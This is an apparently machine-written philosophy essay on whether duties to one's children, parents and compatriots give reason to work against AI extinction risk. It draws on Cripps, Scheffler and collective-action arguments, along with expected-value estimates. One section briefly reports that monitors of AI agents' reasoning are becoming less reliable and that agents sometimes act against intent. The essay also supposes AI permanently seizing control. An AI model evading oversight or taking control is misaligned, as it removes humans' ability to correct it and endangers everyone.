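# Special obligations to family and country as grounds for prioritizing AI risk

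## Special obligations and the usual case for reducing AI risk

A special obligation is a duty that a person owes to particular people because of a relationship, a role, a promise or a past act. Parents owe their own children care that they do not owe to other children, and a borrower owes repayment only to the lender. Most people also think they owe more to their parents, friends and fellow citizens than to strangers. Philosophers have long disagreed about where such duties come from, and some doubt that they exist.

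These duties have lately become relevant to artificial intelligence because many researchers fear an AI catastrophe, meaning an outcome in which advanced AI kills most or all people or permanently takes control from them. The best-known philosophical argument for trying to prevent one is based on the total welfare of everybody who might ever live, but few people think about their own lives that way. A mother who never thinks about the distant future still has a duty to keep her daughter safe. If AI endangers her daughter, she may have a reason to act that doesn't depend on that total.

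### What makes an obligation special

Philosophers contrast special obligations with natural duties, which everyone owes to all persons simply as persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, a woman in a bar learns that someone has poisoned the drink of the man beside her. She must warn him because he is a person. Nothing she has done helps to explain this duty, and anyone else who knew about the poison would have it too. In the second, she has promised a friend to remind him, whenever he starts to drink, that he has given up alcohol for Lent. Her promise helps to explain why she has a duty to remind him. Other people in the bar may know that he has given up alcohol and still have no duty to speak up.

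A related distinction is between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. An agent-neutral reason is one that anybody able to act on it would have. An agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it, so others need not share it. If Mary would enjoy a good dinner, her enjoyment gives Peter a reason to buy her one, and it gives Paul the same reason if he can pay. But if Peter is Mary's friend and Paul is not, the friendship gives Peter a further reason that Paul lacks. If special obligations are what most people take them to be, they are agent-relative. When a danger threatens everyone, everyone already has an agent-neutral reason to reduce it, and a special obligation would give each person an extra reason based on their own ties to particular people.

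Partiality means giving some people's interests more weight because of one's relationship to them. In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange distinguishes permitted partiality from required partiality. If partiality is only permitted, someone may give two units of happiness to an old friend instead of five to a stranger, but would also do nothing wrong by choosing the stranger. If it is required, failing the friend wrongs the friend. Required partiality can be very demanding. A father may have to risk his life to pull his own child out of a river when he would not have to do so for a stranger. A sister's need may come before a stranger's more urgent one. Lange adds that it may sometimes be permissible to harm a third person for the sake of a sister or child when it would be wrong to do the same harm for a stranger.

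The argument for prioritizing AI risk works only if people are required, rather than just permitted, to favor their family and country. If a father were only permitted to favor his son, he could spend his evenings on AI policy for his son's sake, but he would do no wrong by playing the drums instead.

### Duties derived from the general good

Consequentialists judge acts only by their outcomes and count a friend's welfare for no more than anyone else's, but they can still explain why people should look after their own. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued that any wider benevolence grows out of affection for a few people, and that people come to rely on such affection and suffer when it fails. People also know best how to help those close to them. In 1984 Peter Railton went further, arguing that a sophisticated consequentialist should cultivate a disposition to favour loved ones,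 even knowing that it will sometimes lead to a slightly worse act. He reasoned that people who calculate all the time cannot form loving relationships, and that the world would be worse without such relationships.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple test for special obligations. Someone can give *x* units of good to a friend or *x* + 1 to a stranger, and neither choice will later affect her character or the friendship. A consequentialist must say that she should help the stranger. Railton can praise her disposition to help her friend, but must still call the act wrong. Richard Arneson has pointed out that these two judgments are consistent. But they make for an odd picture of friendship, since they imply that every good friend regularly acts wrongly, even if blamelessly.

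Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, offers a case meant to show that relationships carry moral weight of their own. Xander owns two identical cars and has promised one to his wife and the other to his building contractor for the next day, when each has an equally important meeting. Then a thief takes one. The theft excuses him from his promise to the contractor but not from his promise to his wife. Since the promises and the needs are the same, Brogaard concludes that the marriage makes the difference. A consequentialist will answer that the wife would feel the slight more deeply and that more is at stake in a marriage than in a contract. So the case will persuade only those who would still side with the wife without these effects, which is probably most people but not Railton.

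The partial argument for reducing AI risk is independent of the impartial one only if special obligations have weight of their own. If a mother's duty to her daughter is only a good way of serving everybody, it lapses whenever she could do slightly more good for strangers, and an argument from that duty is just a form of the impartial argument. Most philosophers in the field think special obligations do have weight of their own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although Lange considers the debate to be at an impasse.

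### What the duties rest on

The special obligations that are easiest to explain are those people take on voluntarily, as when a bride makes a vow or a builder signs a contract. But nobody chooses their parents or the country of their birth. Samuel Scheffler, who gave the voluntarist objection its usual form, stated it on behalf of the person who bears the duty, asking why an accident of birth should oblige anyone to sacrifice more for some people than for others. Voluntarists object only to additional duties that the person never agreed to, not to natural duties.

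Some philosophers reply that people consent to these obligations tacitly. John Locke argued that anyone who enjoys property within a government's territory tacitly consents to that government. A. John Simmons answered that silence amounts to consent only if people know that the question is open, know how and by when to refuse, and can refuse with bearable consequences. Someone born into a modern state doesn't meet these conditions. Others reply that a commitment can build up over years through many small acts, none of which is a promise. This describes friendship well and may describe parents, most of whom did something to bring a child into their lives, but it doesn't explain a grown daughter's duty to her father.

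The remaining reply is that some duties are unchosen, but it requires a way to separate roles that bind people from roles that do not. The commandant of a concentration camp had a role with clear expectations, but they gave him no moral reason to do anything. Ronald Dworkin proposed that membership binds people only in a true community, whose members regard their responsibilities as personal and as expressing equal concern for every member, but a white supremacist group could pass that test. Michael Hardimon asked instead whether a person would, on reflection, accept the role as meaningful, rational or good. But a good role is not enough either. If the neighbours start a worthwhile reading group and declare everyone on the west side of town a member, nobody is obliged to attend. Even so, most people would rather accept an unclear line between the two kinds of role than conclude that they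 owe their ageing parents no more than they owe anybody else's.

Scheffler himself rejects the voluntarist objection and rests special obligations on the value of relationships. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have good reason to value certain relationships for their own sake, and not only as a means to something else.
2. Valuing a relationship in this way partly consists in seeing it as a source of reasons, and so of special obligations.
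3. Therefore people have good reason to see themselves as having special obligations.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is plausible. A man who says he treasures a friendship but sees in it no reason to visit his friend in hospital does not treasure it. The conclusion is weaker than it looks, though, because it concerns what people have reason to *see* themselves as owing, and a critic may want a further argument that they do owe it. The reading group is a problem here as well, because its unwilling members may have reason to value belonging to it.

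Simon Keller objects that accounts like Scheffler's misplace the source of the duty. Someone who pulls a drowning friend out of the water does it for the friend's sake, not to preserve the friendship. Keller therefore grounds the duty in the loved person's value and need. Strangers have the same value and can have the same need, so he has to explain why they do not have the same claim to help. One promising answer is that each person's need gives everyone a reason to help, and a relationship strengthens that reason, sometimes enough to make it an obligation. This answer suits a danger like AI, which threatens a person's children along with everyone else. It explains loyalty less well, because there seems to be no general reason to be loyal to everyone that a friendship could strengthen.

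Bernard Williams started from the agent's own commitments. He argued that some of them, which he called ground projects, give a life its meaning, and that people would have little reason to go on if morality required them to drop these projects whenever doing so would produce more good. Raising a child can be such a project. But his account supports permissions better than duties, because people can give up a project such as playing the drums without wronging anyone, whereas a parent who gives up on a child wrongs the child. Williams's defenders answer that a joint project can bind those who share it.

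Family and nation fare very differently on these accounts.

| What grounds the duty | One's children | One's parents | Compatriots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary undertaking | Yes, if having or adopting a child counts as taking on the duty | No | Only for people who chose to become citizens |
| Value of the relationship (Scheffler) | Yes | Yes, if the relationship is worth valuing | Only if shared citizenship has value for its own sake |
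| Value of the loved person (Keller) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, as most compatriots are strangers |
| Personal projects (Williams) | A permission, perhaps a duty | A permission, for those whose lives centre on it | A permission, for the few whose lives centre on their country |

A parent's duty survives nearly any choice of theory. A citizen's duty to other citizens depends heavily on which theory is right, and some theories leave it out altogether. Brogaard holds that only loving relationships ground special obligations, and requires of two capable adults that each wants the other to flourish; that cannot be true of millions of people who have never met. Paul Gomberg has argued that favouring compatriots is no more defensible than racism. On the other side, David Miller thinks a relationship can bind when it is valuable in itself and does not inherently involve injustice, and a decent country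 might qualify. Michael Sandel's defence is bolder: family and political community partly make people who they are. In one sense that is obviously true, since upbringing shapes everyone, but bad influences shape people too and nobody owes them anything for it. In the stronger sense, that an American could not have been the same person if born in France, it is hard to believe. (Another complaint, that special obligations reward people who already have the luck to belong, also weighs most heavily against rich nations.)

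### The longtermist case

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people could live in it. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) apply it to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system might take over the world to secure its own aims and then keep control for as long as civilisation lasts. Their calculation relies on impartial aggregation, which adds up everyone's gains and losses with equal weight and favours the largest total. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe within a century, and suppose that a well-spent $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. On their smallest estimate of the future population, 10<sup>14</sup> people, each $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives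 for $100 of antimalarial bed nets. If only the eight billion or so people alive now are counted, the same $100 saves about 0.008 lives, a third of what the nets achieve. On a person-affecting view, an act is judged only by its effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, so a reader who holds this view would have to reject most of the 100-life figure. Greaves and MacAskill argue that their conclusion survives several other ways of valuing outcomes. The argument from special obligations does not assume that everyone's welfare goes into one sum with equal weight or that the far future matters most, the two premises that drive their calculation.

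### Why the danger looks near

The 2021 figure of 0.1% was deliberately cautious, and several people who work on AI now give far higher estimates. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A safety researcher leaving Anthropic gave a similar figure for the next ten years alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These are personal judgements, and nobody has a way to measure the true probability. But if 10% is about right,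 and money still buys as much safety as Greaves and MacAskill supposed, their $100 saves 0.8 lives among people already born, about thirty times as many as it would save if spent on bed nets.

The evidence is firmer on whether developers can control the systems they build. The British government's AI Security Institute stated in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that "alignment is not solved". It said that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, and that recent incidents, including one in its own testing, show that they sometimes do not. The usual safeguard is to have a second AI read an agent's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute's tests of new models before release indicate that many of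 the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers had expected. OpenAI's researchers, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), also expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent, though they call their measures imperfect. AI is also doing more of the work of building AI. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This evidence does not prove that a catastrophe is coming, but it does mean that the main way of catching a misbehaving system is becoming less reliable as AI grows more capable.

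### The argument in its barest form

Put together, the argument from special obligations is short:

1. I must protect these people from serious harm.
2. AI endangers them.
3. I can help to lower the danger.
4. So I have a duty to help.

The argument uses "I" because the duty in its first line is agent-relative. Each person who goes through it has to fill in their own children, parents or compatriots, which some will find easier than others. Nobody has to add up anyone's welfare to reach the conclusion, and if the danger falls within the next ten or twenty years, most of the people at risk are already alive. Other duties can outweigh the resulting duty. A father who ought to help reduce the risk from AI also ought to be home when his children need him, and the argument does not establish which comes first.

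## From a parent's duty of protection to a duty about AI

The first line of that argument is easiest to defend when it is about one's own children. But an AI catastrophe may come after they have grown up, and no parent can prevent one alone, so extending the duty to AI requires further argument. Elizabeth Cripps, a political theorist at the University of Edinburgh, makes such an argument for climate change in *Do Parents Have a Special Duty to Mitigate Climate Change?* (2017). She concludes that parents do owe it to their children to organize against climate change, but she rejects the obvious reason, though that reason is much stronger for AI.

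### A duty that outlasts childhood

Almost everyone agrees that parents must feed and shelter a child and prepare her to live independently. Cripps adds that they must do what they can to preserve the conditions she will need as an adult to stay healthy, form close relationships and run her own life. She argues that the familiar duties make little sense without this one. If a child is starving and her father could feed her but gives her only hugs and bedtime stories, he makes a mockery of caring for her. Cripps thinks much the same of a father who carefully prepares his daughter for an adult life in which she will starve, when he could act now to prevent it.

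Having a duty doesn't always mean having to provide whatever is needed to fulfil it. Suppose Joe has promised Sam a game of tennis, and Sam can't get to the court because his bicycle has broken. Joe doesn't have to drive over and fetch him. But if Joe made the promise as part of a broader commitment to help Sam turn his life around, he probably should. Cripps thinks parents have made this broader kind of commitment, to making their child's life go well, and that they have to change what they do when circumstances change.

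This reasoning assumes the intentionalist account of parenthood, which holds that people acquire parental duties by committing themselves, perhaps only implicitly, to raising a child. Cripps reaches the same conclusion from the causal account, which holds that parents have these duties because they brought into existence someone who is vulnerable to harm. What parents must do depends on what the harms are and when they will occur. If a child is likely to get a dangerous disease at 40 unless she takes a harmless drug at six, her parents should give her the drug if they can.

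The drug is a good comparison for AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report said that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But a parent who expects later systems to be able to do so has the same reason to act early as the parent of the six-year-old. On Cripps's view, parents owe a child this protection even if they hadn't considered the danger before the birth, just as they must vaccinate a child against a disease that appeared after she was born. Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia, thought for a long time about climate change before she had a child, but she wasn't thinking about computers that might end humanity when her son was born three and a half years ago, according to Kalaycı (2026), in *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor*, a Turkish summary of a CNN report on parents' fears.

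Cripps thinks that parents' duty to protect their children does not let everyone else off, because there are also general duties to protect people from such harms. Parents are "doubly required" to act on these. People without children still have the general duties, and usually have parents, siblings or friends whom AI endangers too. An engineer who helped build a dangerous system would have a special obligation because of that past act, with or without children. Cripps accepts that morality may therefore demand more of parents. People already think this way about smaller dangers, as when they expect the parents at a school beside a busy road to campaign hardest for a crossing but think the neighbours should sign the petition as well.

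### Shared duties

Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and one parent can't make AI safe. Cripps answers that several people can have a shared duty to organize for an end that none of them can secure alone. She imagines several fathers stranded with their children for years in a place without schools. None knows enough to educate his own child, but they know different things, and between them they could teach all the children. If there were no prospect of cooperation, each father could truthfully say that he can't educate his child and so has no duty to. Because they could cooperate, he can't say this until he has tried to get the others to join in.

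Each father owes his cooperation to his own child. Philosophers such as Robert Goodin and Henry Shue had already defended shared duties of the world's rich to the world's poor, but those duties belong to the group from the start, because its members could together do a great deal of good with little sacrifice from each. Cripps starts with one parent and one child and never adds up the interests of all the children, so people who reject impartial aggregation can accept the resulting duty.

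The fathers have an easier case than parents worried about AI, because each father can see what his own lessons contribute, while one parent among billions may wonder whether joining in changes anything. Some parents will also do nothing, but Cripps thinks this usually doesn't excuse the others, because the child's need is just as urgent. If free-riding would defeat a plan, though, parents should choose a different one, and she suggests political pressure instead of a movement whose members each cut their own emissions. The same reasoning favours pressing for AI laws over boycotting AI products, because a boycott leaves everyone else free to keep using them.

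### Why private protection defeats the climate argument

The obvious argument for a parental duty about climate change is what Cripps calls the Children's Interests Argument. Climate change threatens the health, lives and communities of today's children. Parents must protect these things and can't do it individually, so they share a duty to organize for lower emissions. Cripps thinks this argument moves too quickly, because parents share a duty to organize only if organizing is necessary to protect their children, and many affluent parents could protect theirs in other ways.

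Cripps drew her evidence from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which indicated that adaptation could keep serious health risks in Europe and North America at a medium level or lower until well into the second half of the century. Emission cuts would take several decades to have an effect. Some rich countries might already have had enough adaptation under way, and very wealthy parents could pay for their children to avoid the worst-hit areas. So the argument establishes only that parents must protect their own children from climate change, which sometimes means working together for local or national adaptation.

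In a note, Cripps mentions a way to rescue the argument for a shared duty. Runaway warming would be faster and far worse than the warming that scientists consider likely. If parents have to insure their children against even fairly small risks of catastrophe, the shared duty follows. Cripps says this idea has potential but does not develop it. It is the main argument for extending the shared duty to AI.

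### Whether parents can protect their children from AI privately

Her objection suggests testing any danger by asking whether a well-off parent could keep one child safe from it without making anyone else safer. The answer varies a good deal among the dangers AI poses.

| Danger | What a well-off parent can do alone | Is that enough? |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Nothing | No |
| AI kills most people | Keep a remote refuge with supplies | It might save the child's life, but not the society she needs |
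| AI permanently takes control from people | Nothing dependable | No |
| AI takes the child's future job | Leave her savings and teach her skills that machines are slow to learn | Often, as long as people keep control |
| Criminals use AI for fraud | Agree on a family password and watch the accounts | Mostly |
| Attackers use AI against local power or water | Store supplies or move away | Usually |

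Extinction is the clearest case, because a family that could leave a flooding coast would have nowhere to go if AI killed everybody. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that "we all live or die as one", and called this a fact of nature. If AI took control without killing people, wealth would protect children little better. A trust fund protects a child only because courts and banks honour it, and an AI that had displaced those institutions would have no need to. So Cripps's objection to the Children's Interests Argument does not apply to AI catastrophe, except for the few families who might survive in a refuge. Even those parents would have failed to preserve the conditions for a decent adult life.

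Private protection works far better against the lesser dangers, such as unemployment. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise (2024) asked how her expectations about AI should change how she raises her three children. One parent replied with a plan to teach practical repair skills and to leave the children social status and a financial nest egg, in case people could no longer rise by their own effort. Wallace (2025), in *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*, wrote in New York magazine that both people who fear AI and people who welcome it are preparing, starting with their own children. If unemployment were the only danger, wealthy parents could meet their duty this way and ignore AI policy. Parents with nothing to leave could not, and they would share a duty to press for public support for people who lose their work, provided this didn't demand too much of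 them. The parent who planned the nest egg expected the rich to do well only "if humans are still in control", so even that plan depends on someone preventing a loss of control.

Wise saw that in many scenarios nothing she did to prepare her children would matter. She responded mainly by changing their daily life, with more travel, more hugs and more fun, in case life is short. That is reasonable, and Wise also approves of trying hard to avert the futures in which everyone dies. Cripps's reasoning makes trying to avert them a duty. If no private preparation can protect a child but organizing with other people might, a parent has to try organizing.

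Climate and AI also differ in how likely the harm is. Climate change was already under way, though many rich families could escape the worst of it. An AI catastrophe may never happen, but nobody could escape one that did. Estimates of its probability vary widely. Axios cites 99.99% from the safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who added that such figures are only gut feeling. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks an AI doomsday is much less likely than a nuclear one. The argument about AI therefore does need the premise that Cripps left in her note, that parents must insure their children against unlikely catastrophes.

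Most parents already act as if they have a duty to protect their children from small risks. In most rich countries fewer than one child in a hundred dies before growing up, yet parents there still buy car seats and keep medicines on a high shelf. Even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill the child during those years would at least double the child's risk of dying young. A parent who has looked into the matter and agrees with LeCun may put the chance far below 1% and therefore owe much less. Cripps doesn't excuse people who deny climate change when they could easily have found out the facts, but a parent who doubts AI risk can't look up a comparable consensus on the odds of a catastrophe.

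### Grandchildren and a just world

Since the obvious argument fails for climate change, Cripps relies on others. Her Indirect Further Descendants Argument starts from the observation that parents suffer when their children do. Someone whose child becomes seriously ill has suffered a harm that nothing can make up for. Parents therefore can't secure their daughter's life without also protecting the children and grandchildren she may have, who will live when climate risks are much greater and money buys less safety. They still owe this duty to the daughter. She may never have children, and the decision will be hers. Cripps replies that the chance to be a parent is central to most people's plans, and that parents can't assume their child will be an exception. If they can, they should spare her a choice between having children who will be in great danger and having none.

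This argument adds nothing if AI kills everyone within twenty years, because the daughter dies too. It matters for parents who expect the danger later. A father who thinks catastrophe is at least fifty years away may expect his ten-year-old to have lived most of her life by then, but her own children could still be in their twenties.

Cripps wants parents to spare their children a choice that some adults already feel they face. Kalaycı describes mothers who question what it meant to bring children into this world. Wise considered whether having children was fair to them, and decided that a reasonably happy life that ends early is better than no life. Her older children agreed that they were glad to be alive even if humanity doesn't last much longer. That is a good answer to someone who thinks it wrong to have children now, but it doesn't remove the parent's own distress, which is what Cripps's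 argument is about.

Cripps's Just World Argument concerns suffering that the child herself escapes. Cripps holds that people have weighty reasons to pursue their own interests, meet the needs of those they love, and relieve anyone's severe suffering. When suffering is widespread and no institution deals with it, a person could always do more, and she can't reconcile these reasons. Cripps compares this person to a woman whose brother has a genetic condition that will slowly incapacitate him. The woman must take time and money from the rest of her life to prepare to care for him or to promote medical research. Cripps argues that parents should spare their children a lifetime of such conflict, and that this requires them to help make the world less unjust.

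For AI, the argument is most useful when parents succeed in protecting their own child. Suppose their savings let their daughter live comfortably while AI has left millions of people unable to earn a living. If she is troubled by their suffering, her parents had a reason, for her sake, to care what happened to those workers. A sceptic might object that many comfortable people today seem untroubled by extreme poverty. Cripps answers that parents should allow for the possibility that their child will mind, as arguably everyone should. But the argument also presupposes strong moral reasons to help strangers, and Cripps concedes that, unlike her other arguments, it would fail if nobody had general duties of justice. It therefore offers little to a reader who accepts special obligations but doubts general duties to strangers.

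### How parents have made the appeal

Yudkowsky's article in TIME contains the best-known appeal of this kind. He quotes an email from his partner, whose daughter Nina had lost a tooth in the same week that OpenAI's model GPT-4 did very well on standardized tests. The lost tooth had upset her because she feared that Nina would not get to grow up. The email shows that two people sincerely expected a catastrophe, but their expectation is not evidence that one is coming. Later in the article, Yudkowsky writes that the drastic measures he wants will pass only if policymakers realize that "their own kids are going to die too". This argument appeals to each lawmaker's special obligation to their own children, and it gives all lawmakers a reason to support the same policy even though the children differ. It also relies on the fact that lawmakers can't protect their children from extinction privately,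 as they can from failing public schools by paying for private ones.

The argument doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone, and it doesn't show that his proposed policy is right. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, and wanted governments to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. A parent who accepts the duty might still oppose this policy if she thinks the airstrike is more likely to kill her children than the data centre is.

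Parental fear became a public matter in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) reported for CNN that Molly Kinder saw warnings of an AI apocalypse on social media while walking home from her children's elementary school. Kinder had founded an organization on AI's effects on society, but she said she reacted as a mother, according to Kalaycı. Black told CNN that she felt as if a small group of people were holding everyone hostage. Her remark implies an argument against imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, but that argument would be equally strong if she had no son. Kinder later proposed a group called Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk, and a mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington to ask her representatives to stop AI development.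 Both women were looking for other people to act with, as the stranded fathers in Cripps's example should do.

A poll cited in the same report found that 64% of Americans think AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence, but the spread of this fear is weak evidence that the danger is real. In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, while a nearly identical resignation post in 2024 drew 6.1 million. He suggested that part of the difference may be explained by an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true beliefs as easily as to false ones. A parent who wants to know whether the second line of the argument is true therefore has to look at the evidence about AI systems and ignore how many other parents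 are frightened.

The larger campaigns that feature parents have mostly been about risks other than extinction. In February 2026 activists began an $8 million advertising campaign in the United States, according to *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind it, published a statement by Megan Garcia, who brought the country's first lawsuit against an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The Alliance for a Better Future, which also started in 2026, launched with a video of parents telling Congress how chatbots had harmed their children, Fox News reported. These parents speak from experience and make a serious case for regulating chatbots. But Cripps's objection has some force, because parents can keep a young child away from chatbots, as Wise tries to do. Garcia would answer that AI often enters children's lives without their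 parents realizing it. In any case, rules that made chatbots safe for teenagers could leave the risk of extinction unchanged.

Other appeals to parents offer little more than alarm. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Here for Your Children*, Descovich (2026) warned parents that if they were ignorant of AI, they could surrender their children to the "darkest psychological abyss" in human history. Motherly's *Raising kids in the age of AI* is more hopeful. It presents Michele Jawando's argument that parents are the most powerful force shaping what AI becomes. Jawando heads the Omidyar Network, which funds social causes. If she is even partly right, parents can't excuse themselves from organizing by saying it is hopeless.

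### What the duty costs a parent

A duty to help avert an AI catastrophe may seem to ask too much of parents, who are already short of time and money. Cripps limits the shared duty in two ways. There must be a collective plan that spreads the work without placing an unreasonable burden on anyone who takes part, and no parent has to bear an unreasonable burden in trying to set it up. She thinks very poor parents and some others, such as people who look after a seriously ill relative, are exempt. She also suspects that people can reasonably be asked to bear more for their own child than for strangers.

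For most people the first steps are easy, because Cripps allows parents to join existing efforts, including those by people without children. ControlAI, a campaign group, says that more than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign on extinction risk from AI, in part because members of the public have sent them thousands of messages. Sending a message takes a few minutes. Joining a day of protest, such as the one that Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for 20 October 2026, is a bigger sacrifice, but most employees could manage it. The collective cost is harder to judge for AI than for climate change, for which Cripps could cite estimates of 1% to 2% of GDP. It depends on the policy, since requiring companies to test their models would cost far less than a worldwide halt, which would also delay any benefits from AI.

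The greater danger for a committed parent is doing too much. Cripps mentions Mrs Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House*, who is so absorbed in her charitable projects that she neglects her own family. Cripps also notes that, given traditional gender roles, mothers are at particular risk of being overburdened. A group called something like Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk could easily add to that risk.

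## How much one person can do for the people they love

A parent who accepts the duty and has time to spare may still wonder what her own effort would change. Economists call something a public good if everybody can enjoy it whether or not they paid for it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. Safety from extinction is about as pure an example as there could be. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, an economic case addressed to governments, relies on the fact that whoever reduces the risk reduces it for roughly eight billion people at once. This makes AI safety look like a very good use of effort to someone who counts all of those people, but it is the main weakness of the argument from family duty for a mother who is thinking of her daughter, because she would supply all of the effort and her family would get less than a billionth of the benefit.

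### A gift that lowers the risk by one in a billion

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the mother gives enough money to AI safety to lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective* collects the thresholds that spending on existential risk (extinction and other permanent disasters) is supposed to meet, and their median is a risk reduction of 2.17 × 10<sup>-13</sup> per dollar. At that rate, one in a billion costs about $4,600. The rate comes from thresholds rather than measurements, so the true cost could be many times higher or lower.

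If the mother loves five people, her gift saves 0.000000005 expected lives among them. Among all 8.2 billion people, it saves about 8 expected lives. That 8 is an average, since her gift has only a one in a billion chance of saving anyone. Giving her loved ones extra weight hardly changes the comparison. If each of them counts as much as a thousand strangers, they still account for less than a millionth of the gift's value. Each would have to count as much as 1.6 billion strangers for them to account for half of it.

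If her daughter has 70 years left to live, the gift adds about two seconds to the daughter's life expectancy. Almost anything else the mother could buy her for $4,600, such as tutoring, therapy or a safer car, would do her more good. Giving more doesn't change the comparison, because the cost rises along with the benefit. If a father spends his whole career on AI safety and lowers the risk by one in a million, his daughter gains 37 minutes of life expectancy. He could have spent that much time with her by coming home early once.

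### What would justify a large sacrifice

The mother can defend her gift by pointing to the eight lives, but she gets that number by adding up a one-in-a-billion chance for each of 8.2 billion people, nearly all of them strangers. Special obligations were supposed to support work on AI risk without any such sum. Without the strangers, the benefit to her family is too small to justify the gift.

She doesn't have to be a longtermist to defend it, since the calculation counts only people who are already alive. She doesn't have to be impartial either. If she values a stranger's life at only a thousandth of a loved one's, the eight lives are still worth 0.008 of a loved one's life, which is more than a million times the gift's benefit to her own five people. That is equivalent to paying about $560,000 to save one loved one, which many parents would do if they had the money. So even a very partial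 person can have a strong reason to give, but almost all of its strength comes from the benefit to strangers.

### A fair share in a joint effort

Cripps's idea of shared duties suggests that the mother shouldn't consider her gift in isolation. Suppose 100 million parents each give $4,600 and every gift works as well as hers. Together they lower the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, and each of their children gains about seven years of expected life. (This assumes that the initial risk is at least 10% and, optimistically, that later gifts achieve as much as early ones.) Most parents would gladly pay $4,600 for that. Love for their children therefore gives parents a strong reason to want a tax or another scheme that makes everybody pay, but almost no reason to pay alone.

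It is harder to say whether she owes her share before such a scheme exists. Philosophers have discussed this question at length for other collective problems. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, uses an example from Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men in a desert are in agony from thirst, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water. These people can pour their pints into a cart, which will carry the water to the men to be shared equally. If most of them do, the men's suffering will ease. But a single pint gives each man only one extra drop, which seems too little to affect how he feels.

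Nefsky argues that it begs the question to say each person should pour in her pint because that is her part in a joint project. Someone who thinks her pint is useless will not see why pouring it in counts as doing her part. Defenders could reply that pouring it in expresses solidarity with the men, but she could express that by holding up a supportive banner and keep the water. Similarly, a parent who contributed to AI safety only to express concern could express it in a post instead and keep the $4,600.

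The philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren try to avoid both objections by arguing that anyone who adds water to the cart participates in the group that relieves the men, and that this is reason enough to add it. They apply this even to someone who is sure that nobody else will contribute, because she still belongs to a possible group. Nefsky answers that by this standard she would also have a reason not to walk down a quiet street, since people would be crushed if the whole city walked down it at once. Nefsky also asks whether just adding to a total is worth anything, and imagines two starving hikers who need one granola bar each from a vending machine that charges four dollars a bar and gives no change. If the machine already holds eight dollars, a ninth adds to the total but produces no more food, so adding to the total gives nobody a reason to put it in.

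The mother's gift lowers the risk slightly, unlike the useless ninth dollar, but it does very little for her daughter. Fairness can strengthen her reason to give, because a parent who pays nothing while others protect her child is free riding. But she owes this to the other parents, and only if they are doing their part. When everyone else is certain to refuse, cooperating alone is pointless, as *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) observes, and the fault lies with those who refuse. People also can't put others in their debt just by starting something useful, so the uninvited members of the neighbours' reading group owe it nothing. However, nearly everybody wants to avoid extinction, so a broad scheme with modest contributions would probably oblige those it protects to contribute. Taxpayers who fund bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute already pay a small share of this kind.

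Where no adequate scheme exists, some philosophers think people have a duty to create one. Collins assigns this duty to people who could help by organizing when no existing body can act. Kahn builds on Collins's account but assigns the duty to people who would otherwise keep contributing to the harm. Kahn's version applies much more clearly to AI engineers and investors than to a nurse who has never used a chatbot. Collins's version depends heavily on whether governments could already control the danger. If they could, parents need a way to make their governments act more than they need a new organization.

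### Votes and other cheap acts

Most people can put pressure on a government with very little effort. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that in the American presidential election of 2008, a vote in the states where it mattered most had about a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one candidate's policies would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A vote for that candidate in one of those states would then lower the risk by one in a billion, as much as the $4,600 gift, and take perhaps an hour.

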